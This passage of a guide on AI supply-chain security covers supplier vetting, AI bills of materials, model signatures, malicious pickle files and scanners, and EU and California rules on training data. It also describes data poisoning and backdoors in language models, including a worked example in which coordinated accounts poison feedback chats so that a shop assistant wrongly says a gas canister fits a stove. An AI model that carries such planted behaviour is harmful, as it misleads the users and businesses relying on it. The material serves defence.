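| Where does the training data come from, and how do you ensure its quality? | A list of sources with dates, and accuracy figures for each language or group of users |
| How do you know nobody has tampered with it? | Hashes of each dataset version, and results of tests with planted poison |
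| How do you limit the damage if training data leaks out? | The types of personal data removed, and results of attempts to extract the rest |
| How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised? | A signature and the file format |
| How do you know nobody has maliciously modified the model? | The base model's hash, and a comparison of the product with that model |
| How do you know the model isn't hiding malware? | Scan reports that name the tools and their versions |
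| How does the model cope with unusual inputs? | Results on inputs designed to fool it |

Evidence matters because most of the original questions begin with "How do you", and any salesperson can answer them by describing the supplier's processes as rigorous. A request for test results is harder to answer if the supplier has never tested its filters.

The guidance also tells organisations to identify their suppliers' subcontractors and make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. It suggests contract terms that restrict the use of customer data for training, specify where in the cloud that data is kept, grant audit rights, provide for continuity of service, and divide security responsibilities between customer and supplier.

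The law firm should add two terms of its own. Hartwell should give notice before it changes the base model, since the change could invalidate all earlier testing. The ban on training should also cover conversations that employees submit through feedback buttons.

### Know Your Supplier

Banks have to find out who their customers are before opening an account. Sherman argues that organisations should vet their AI suppliers in a similar way, under a "Know Your Supplier" rule.

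One check is to establish who the supplier is, including its owners, its country of incorporation, and any sign that it is a criminal front or open to pressure from a hostile government. This applies to every source of data, and the name on a website may not be enough to identify the source. If a university's site offers a collection of test images, the university may have made them, or it may let outsiders upload whatever they like. Sherman also warns against unknowingly hiring freelance labellers with a history of illegal hacking.

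The other part is checking whether the supplier's own security is good enough. European data protection law already requires this of companies that pass personal data to vendors. Sherman suggests independent audits, a trial period for new suppliers and quarterly reviews.

These checks are useful against dishonest or careless suppliers. They would probably keep out a data seller with a false address, and they might expose a labelling firm that leaves its project files open to anyone with the link. They are much less useful against poisoned data that an honest supplier has copied from the web.

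A buyer's bargaining power also limits how closely it can vet a supplier. A government department can demand an audit from a company that wants its business, but a law firm with 40 staff will not get one from a leading AI developer. The firm can still choose among products, turn off training on its data, and run its own tests.

### What goes into an AI bill of materials

Software companies often give customers a software bill of materials, a structured list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, customers can search their lists to see whether they are affected. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the idea to models and datasets. The guidance tells organisations to require one from suppliers and to keep it up to date.

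The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and have since added fields for AI. A shortened AIBOM for LeaseCheck might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | LeaseCheck 2.3 |
| Supplier | Hartwell Ltd |
| Hash of the model file | SHA-256, beginning 91c4 |
| Base model | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Allen Institute for AI |
| Base model's pretraining data | Dolma 3 |
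| Fine-tuning data | Hartwell Leases, version 12: 36,000 clauses labelled by a contractor and 6,000 written by a named teacher model |
| Software | PyTorch and 41 other packages, listed separately |
| Licence | Commercial |
| Intended use | Finding unusual clauses in English commercial leases |
| Known limitations | Not tested on Scottish leases or scanned documents |
| Safety tests | Results for planted clauses, March 2026 |

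If the contractor later admits that an employee falsified labels in version 12, the law firm can see at once that its product is affected. It could not tell this from an entry that read "proprietary legal data".

Public information about most models is too thin to fill in such a table. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to build CycloneDX records from the public pages of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores a record out of 100 by adding up, over five categories,

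(fields present / total fields) × points available

and then deducting penalties for missing important fields. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

Even the score of 54.31 makes the records look better than they are, because every record got the full 20 points for basic structure, such as a format name and serial number. No record scored below 46.6. The category that matters most for vetting covers datasets, limitations and risks. It is worth 30 points, and on average the records had less than a fifth of its fields. Only 39.35% named any dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% included a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 0.22% had a meaningful one.

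These records show what model publishers disclose in public, not what a supplier would write for a paying customer. The tool probably missed some information too, since it implausibly found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 records. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules affect the results, and they advise users not to treat the existence of an AIBOM as proof that it is complete. Even a complete AIBOM may still be inaccurate, since the supplier usually fills it in.

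### Is it the model the supplier released?

Someone who downloads a model can check the file itself, starting with its signature. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, and that customers can check the signatures with a free program.

According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), publishers sign models, but checking the signature on download is still a manual step, so the customer has to remember to do it. An add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on servers, can check signatures automatically, but only for jobs that an administrator has labelled. Signatures may eventually cover more than the files. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format that NVIDIA uses, is working to include details such as training data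 sources.

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the version the developer signed. Quantising stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and a third party has often made the copy. The copy's hash can't match the original's, so to verify it, someone would have to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models. None recorded everything needed to reproduce its files from the signed original. The missing details include the settings used to build the compression program, which can change how it rounds numbers. After working out the missing settings for four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The problem is therefore mostly poor record-keeping, and a buyer can avoid it by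 compressing the signed original in-house.

The guidance suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model to disrupt hidden malware and some poisoning. These changes are weak protection against backdoors, which often survive fine-tuning on clean data. The altered model also no longer matches its signature, so the buyer should check the signature first and keep the original.

Models can also be altered after training, as Microsoft researchers demonstrated in November 2026, and no check of the training data would reveal it. Microsoft advises comparing every version of a model with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). This requires a trustworthy copy of the base model, which is another reason to ask for its hash.

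The guidance recommends entering a version in a register of approved models once it has passed, and testing each new version before adding it. Software should load only the exact versions in the register, not the newest version under the same name. A customer of a hosted service has no file to register, but can ask the supplier for a fixed version that will remain available until a stated date.

### Files that can run code

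A model is mostly a long list of numbers, but some file formats can also carry instructions. The best known is Python's pickle format, which stores the steps for rebuilding an object. Those steps can include running other programs, so just loading a malicious pickle file can give an attacker control of the computer. Safetensors and GGUF hold only data, and the guidance recommends formats of this kind wherever possible.

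Refusing all pickle files would rule out some models from reputable developers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A buyer who needs such a model can convert it to a safer format on a quarantined machine or use a restricted loader, which permits only approved operations. According to the guidance, safer methods rarely have significant downsides, but one restricted loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

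A safer file format protects the computer that loads the model, but it does not protect the model's behaviour. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so it survives conversion to another format. Some formats with a good reputation are also unsafe in practice. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face's built-in scanners missed malicious test files in several formats, including skops, which is meant as a safer alternative to pickle.

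### What malware scanners miss

Most model scanners search a file for suspicious instructions without running it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that runs each model on an isolated machine and monitors it for harmful actions, such as reading passwords and sending them elsewhere. Ali and Case tried it on 145,000 models uploaded to three sharing sites over six weeks in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 it checked from Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days without any warning from the site.

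Ali and Case then ran four existing scanners on the same 41 models. They also compared all five tools on an independent test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Scanner | Caught, of the 41 found online | Caught, of 84 in the test set | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 |
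| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models doesn't show how well it detects malicious models, because ModelShield itself found those 41. In a cross-check on 10,000 models, the other four scanners together flagged 565, of which eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight. On the test set it missed 37 malicious models, though 23 of them only did something harmless when they ran, such as printing a message.

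The older scanners' results also depend heavily on the files tested. Fickling did well on the models found online but failed almost completely on the test set, partly because it couldn't read a common type of package. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless models here, but 25.1% of the 706 that Qin and colleagues tested. A single catch rate in a vendor's brochure is therefore a poor guide to how a scanner will do on the buyer's files.

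A scanner that only reads the file can miss instructions in an unfamiliar package, while one that runs the model misses code that waits for a certain date or needs Windows. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds. ModelShield typically takes about 12 seconds per model, which is negligible for a company that adopts a few models a year. Reviewing the alarms takes longer. In the cross-check, only about one flagged model in 70 was malicious, and staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

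### Acceptance tests on the buyer's own cases

The law firm should also test whether LeaseCheck can read a lease, which these file checks don't show. It can use its own past cases, where experienced lawyers already know the right answers. It should keep those cases private, because the supplier could otherwise train the product on them, and it would then do better in the test than in real use. The guidance adds that the test set must also be protected from corruption, since comparing the product's answers with corrupted ones is worthless.

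The number of cases determines what a clean result means. If the program fails on a share p of leases, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen ones without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases would be about 5%. After 300 cases without a failure, the firm can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. After only 30 such cases, it could only rule out rates above about 10%.

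This arithmetic applies to leases like those in the test. It doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger never appears there, and customers of a hosted service can't run the trigger searches described earlier. Varying the landlords, dates and addresses in the test cases may expose a few natural triggers. The firm should also test the exact version it will use, with any compression already applied, because an attacker can design a model that works normally until someone compresses it.

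### What a supplier can certify

A buyer who can't inspect the training data may want the supplier to vouch for it. In their May 2025 joint guidance on data security, the Australian agency and its partners urge buyers to seek attestations that data is free of known compromise.

A supplier's statement that its training data contains no known poison is nearly meaningless for a model trained on the web. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, and the detectors described earlier miss whole classes of attack. The supplier may also keep its sources secret, so the buyer can't check the claim. Relying on the word "known" may also lead buyers to reward less careful suppliers, because a company that has never looked for poison can sign honestly, while one that searches hard and finds a doubtful batch has to explain it.

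Sherman concedes that much of the AI supply chain is opaque and that many public datasets have unclear origins, but he argues that ordinary software has the same problem. Vendors rarely show customers their source code or a full list of subcontractors, and customers manage the risk with audits and continuous monitoring. He proposes that buyers ask suppliers to attest to the measures they take against poisoning, such as filtering. Government agencies could require their suppliers of trained models to explain how they tested the models for backdoors.

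This is a better request because the supplier can answer it truthfully without revealing its sources, and the answer can be checked. Suppose Hartwell states that it planted 1,000 poisoned clauses in a copy of its dataset and that its filters removed 900. The law firm can infer that the filters would force an attacker using the same kind of poison to plant about ten times as many examples to get the same number through. The firm can ask an independent tester to repeat the experiment, and it has grounds for a legal claim if Hartwell never ran it.

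The catch rate still applies only to the kind of poison Hartwell planted, and a supplier that chooses its own test will tend to choose one it can pass. Large customers, or many small ones acting through a trade association, could specify the test or have an outside auditor design it. The attestation should also name the model version and the date, because results for LeaseCheck 2.3 are weak evidence about version 2.4 if Hartwell has retrained it on new data.

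## Running the process inside an organisation

A customer can ask a supplier for evidence that its data is sound, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data has to produce that evidence itself, and again every time it retrains. Much of the work is deciding in advance who checks each source and who can stop a release.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The main official advice is the data security guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in May 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Britain and New Zealand. It divides an AI system's life into six stages from a NIST framework and covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data (poisoning) and data drift.

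| Stage | Examples of data security work | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Working out likely threats, planning for privacy | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Checking integrity and authenticity, anonymising | Supply chain, modified data |
| Build and use the model | Protecting data and training systems from tampering | Supply chain, modified data |
| Verify and validate | Security tests, including simulated attacks | Supply chain, modified data |
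| Deploy and use | Access controls, watching for odd behaviour | All three |
| Operate and monitor | Risk assessments, incident planning, audits | All three |

It also recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record provenance.
2. Verify that data has not changed in storage or transit.
3. Sign each revision.
4. Use trusted computing infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
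6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep repeating the risk assessment.

Seven of these (2 to 7, and 9) are ordinary data security, which doesn't stop poison already in the data when it arrives. For that, the guidance offers the checks from earlier sections, such as filtering, anomaly detection and comparing sources.

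The agencies consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering data at web scale, and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They also advise organisations that lack the resources for due diligence not to use web-crawled data until better ways of establishing trust exist. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every language model, because nobody can do due diligence on trillions of tokens. The advice is more practical for fine-tuning data, since a company can usually do without a crawl or limit it to sites it knows.

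A less noticed recommendation is to classify a system's output at the same level as its input. Under that rule, a company should not give the public access to an assistant trained on confidential chats unless it removes the confidential details before training.

### Giving every source an owner

Suppose Fellgate, an online camping shop with 250 employees, has an assistant that answers customers' questions about tents, stoves and climbing gear. Fellgate sells in the European Union and California. Every month it fine-tunes a fresh copy of an open-weight model on 60,000 examples. Of these, 30,000 come from product pages its crawler copies, 20,000 from a question-and-answer dataset it bought, and 10,000 from customers' chats.

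Fellgate sorts its sources into risk tiers by asking whether a stranger could change the data and whether a bad example could lead to an injury, a leak or a large financial loss. A source is high risk if both answers are yes, medium risk if one is, and low risk if neither is. The bought dataset is medium risk because it covers gas stoves but comes from a known supplier under contract. The base model also counts as a source, and it is high risk because strangers wrote most of its pretraining data.

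| Source | Owner | Tier | Entry check | Stop rule | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Head of engineering | High | Signature, file format, malware scan, fixed tests | Hash differs from the approved version | Model hash, developer's training summary |
| Crawled product pages | Catalogue manager | High | Approved sites only, comments removed, comparison with manuals | Site has changed hands, or a safety fact contradicts the manual | Address, date, hash |
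| Bought dataset | Purchasing manager | Medium | Name of teacher model, duplicates, word counts, 200 examples read | More than 4 bad examples in the 200 | Contract, version, hash |
| Customers' chats | Head of customer support | High | Consent, masking, 5 chats a month per account, 30-day delay, word counts | Mentions of a product reach 5 times normal | Account code, date, hash |

Most source owners are not engineers. A catalogue manager knows which canister fits which stove, and is more likely to notice a wrong answer than someone who only sees text files. Owners can stop their own source, but they can't approve a release. That decision belongs to a release manager who brings in no data and isn't judged on meeting release dates.

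Fellgate sets the numbers in its stop rules before any data arrives, because a team close to a deadline can easily find a reason to accept a fifth bad example. For the bought dataset, it uses a standard sampling test, which rejects the dataset if more than four examples in a sample of 200 are bad. The test will reject a decent dataset, with 1% bad examples, about 5% of the time. It will reject a dataset with 5% bad examples 97% of the time.

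This checks the quality of the supplier's work but does little against poisoning. If someone had planted 50 examples among the 20,000, the sample would almost certainly include fewer than the five needed to trigger the rule.

### From alert to rollback

In early September, August's chats are still within their 30-day delay when the word counter flags a gas canister called the Calder 230. Customers normally mention it in about 12 chats a month, but in August it came up in 82.

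The head of customer support first looks for an innocent explanation, such as a sale, a recall or a popular video, since most alerts have one. She finds none, but she sees that 70 of the chats come from 14 accounts, all opened in the last week of June, which each contributed the maximum of five. In each of these chats, the user coaxes the assistant into saying that the canister fits a certain stove, then clicks thumbs up. According to the stove's manual, the canister doesn't fit and may leak.

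She stops the batch, which protects the next version of the assistant but not the one customers are using. The release manager searches the lineage records for the 14 account codes and finds 45 of their chats in July's batch. That batch helped train version 9, which went live on 1 September. July's total was 57 mentions, just under the 60 that would have set off an alert.

The release manager then asks versions 8 and 9 about the canister in 50 different wordings. Version 8 never answers that the canister fits the stove, and version 9 does so nine times. If both versions were equally prone to this mistake, all nine wrong answers would come from version 9 in only about one in 760 such tests.

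She doesn't need to prove that there was an attack before acting. If p is the chance that leaving version 9 running causes serious harm, going back to version 8 is worthwhile when

p > cost of rolling back / cost of the harm

Version 8 cannot answer questions about the newest products, so staff would have to answer them, at a cost of perhaps €5,000. If a gas accident would cost €500,000, a 1% chance of one is enough to justify the rollback, and Fellgate switches back that afternoon.

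Repairing the model is easy here because Fellgate starts from the original base model every month. It deletes everything the 14 accounts contributed and looks for other accounts with the same pattern. It also removes September's chats about the canister, since some contain version 9's wrong answers. Then it fine-tunes again.

The joint guidance says that organisations should not store suspicious data, but following this literally would destroy the evidence. A more sensible reading is that they should keep the data out of the training database but hold a sealed copy in quarantine until the investigation ends. The copy needs a deletion date, because any chats in it can contain personal details.

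Fellgate finds from its logs that version 9 gave four customers answers stating that the canister would fit. The company contacts them the same day and informs the stove's manufacturer. No personal data has leaked, so the EU's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches doesn't apply. In an internal report, Fellgate records the alert, the affected versions, who decided what and when, and two changes. It lowers the alert threshold for gas and climbing products to three times normal, which will cause more false alarms, and expands the fixed tests with questions about which canister fits which stove.

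Fellgate never learns who ran the accounts. It may have been a rival, or a hiking club whose members believed the canister was safe. Fellgate would have made the same decisions either way.

The joint guidance mentions incident response planning but doesn't set out steps like these. Drawing on the guidance, the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) advises organisations to update response plans, audit existing AI projects, and have several departments review them. The audit is easy to put off, but it matters because an older project may have no account codes to search when something goes wrong.

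### Matching the effort to the risk

The less control a company has over a source, the more it gains from narrowing that source before adding detectors. Fellgate probably reduces its risk more by crawling 300 approved sites instead of the open web than by running another statistical test on the pages it collects. Fellgate controls the manuals for its own-brand tents, so they need only a named editor and a hash.

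How strictly data should be checked depends as much on what the model can do as on where the data came from. If Fellgate let the assistant issue refunds or run commands, the same chats would need stricter checks, because a planted behaviour could then cause losses without a person acting on the answer.

A shop with eight employees could avoid most of this work by using an already trained model that searches the shop's product manuals before answering. The shop would then need to vet only the model's supplier and the manuals. An error in a manual would still produce wrong answers, but correcting the manual would fix them.

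If it does fine-tune, it can skip voting among separate models, differential privacy, public logs and the detectors that examine a model's internal calculations. It can probably do without the guidance's more demanding infrastructure, such as certified storage devices and secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, for whom such equipment is easier to justify.

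Even the smallest firm should keep a list of sources with dates and hashes, around a hundred fixed test questions, and a copy of the previous version that it can restore. Someone other than the person who collected the data should approve its use. A spreadsheet is enough for the records. Fellgate's rollback depended on these basics and used no advanced detector.

### What companies and developers disclose

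Good figures on how many companies run checks like these are hard to find. In the IO survey described earlier, managers reported attacks they believed they had suffered, not the checks they ran. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Poisoning was the attack that worried the organisations most.

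In 2024, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that all the main attacks researchers study were possible against systems in real use, but that researchers often assumed attackers had more inside information than they usually would. Neither study used a random sample, and the interviews took place before chatbots became common products, so the studies are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how many firms are prepared.

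The leading developers disclose little about poisoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and OpenAI's for GPT-5 (August 2025) list broad types of training data and describe filtering in general terms, but neither gives a catch rate for planted poison. The joint guidance says developers should ideally be able to provide test results showing that their filters work, and both cards fall well short of that.

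The Anthropic card describes an accidental contamination in which transcripts from a study of deceptive AI got into the training data. Early versions of the model sometimes repeated details from the fictional scenarios that researchers had used in the study. The problem was noticeable only because those details were strange.

The security sections of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety frameworks dealt mainly with preventing the theft of model parameters. Protection against theft also makes it harder for an intruder to tamper with a model, but it doesn't keep out poisoned data collected in a web crawl.

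California law has produced further disclosures, but they are no more detailed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The disclosure from xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, also names only broad groups.

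### What the law requires

As of December 2026, four rules bear most directly on training data, and only one of them mentions poisoning.

| Rule | Who must comply | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Data governance, with no mention of poisoning |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate" |
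| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | A public summary of training content, with no mention of poisoning |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | Since January 2026 | Public documentation of training data, with no mention of poisoning |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, which include employment, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

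Article 15 has the strongest wording. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers will need measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This covers poisoned base models as well as poisoned datasets. The article doesn't specify a test, a detection rate or a maximum attack success rate. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

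The Omnibus kept that wording but added another way to comply. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. It is unclear how much evidence regulators will expect companies that comply this way to provide about data poisoning.

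Complying with Article 10 could indirectly help companies catch some poisoned data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, providers must manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, examine it for bias, and make it as free of errors as possible. A false label counts as an error even if someone planted it deliberately. But a company could follow all these steps and still miss a hidden trigger or a slant like the one in *Phantom Transfer*.

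Neither article covers Fellgate's shopping assistant, which is not a high-risk system. If the company built a tool on the same model to rank job applicants, both would apply to that tool from December 2027. Fellgate would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and technical access Fellgate needs to comply. The amended Act lets smaller providers scale their quality management to their size, but they must still reach the required level of protection.

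Article 53 applies to whoever provides the general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines says a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Fellgate's examples average 500 tokens, that is 30 million tokens a month, or about 0.0005% of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's main training stage. The duty to publish therefore stays with the base model's developer.

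That developer must publish a summary of the training data even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries says the summary must list the large public datasets used, describe other sources, and disclose any use of data from the provider's own users. Providers that scrape data must name the top 10% of domains, or, for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. Providers that keep training a model on new data generally have to update the summary every six months. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

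Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, say these summaries are meant to provide transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The summaries are less useful for security. Fellgate could use a list of the biggest domains to check whether a developer relied heavily on a known propaganda site, but a cheap expired domain with a few hundred poisoned pages would almost certainly be among the 90% that the developer need not name.

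Article 53 also requires developers to give more detailed documentation to companies that build on their models, but most open-source models are exempt from this requirement, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Fellgate may therefore get less information about a free model than about a commercial one, unless the developer publishes its data voluntarily, as the Allen Institute does. Stricter rules apply to the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines these rules under Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't mention data poisoning.

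Under California's AB 2013, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, a company counts as a developer if it substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. Fine-tuning qualifies when it materially changes how the system works or performs. Fellgate therefore probably has to publish documentation in California for fine-tuning that creates no such duty in the EU, and update it as new versions come out. The law lists 12 topics for the documentation, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought them, and whether it cleaned them, though a developer that did no cleaning can comply by saying so.

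AB 2013 remains in force while xAI challenges it as a violation of free speech. A federal judge refused to block it in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by the end of that month, according to Popular AI. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

California also has a law for the largest developers, SB 53, aimed at catastrophic accidents and misuse. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The version signed in September 2025 requires these developers to publish how they protect unreleased model parameters from theft and tampering, but has no specific rule on poisoned training data.

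California enacted further laws in September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes how two of them, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. If asked, such auditors could eventually run the planted-poison tests that small customers can't demand on their own.

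Another of the new laws, SB 923, extends Californians' right to have a business delete their data. The right now covers personal information the business collected about them from elsewhere, as well as what they provided themselves. A deletion request to Fellgate could therefore cover data in the bought dataset and the crawled pages, so Fellgate needs to be able to find one person's details in all its sources.
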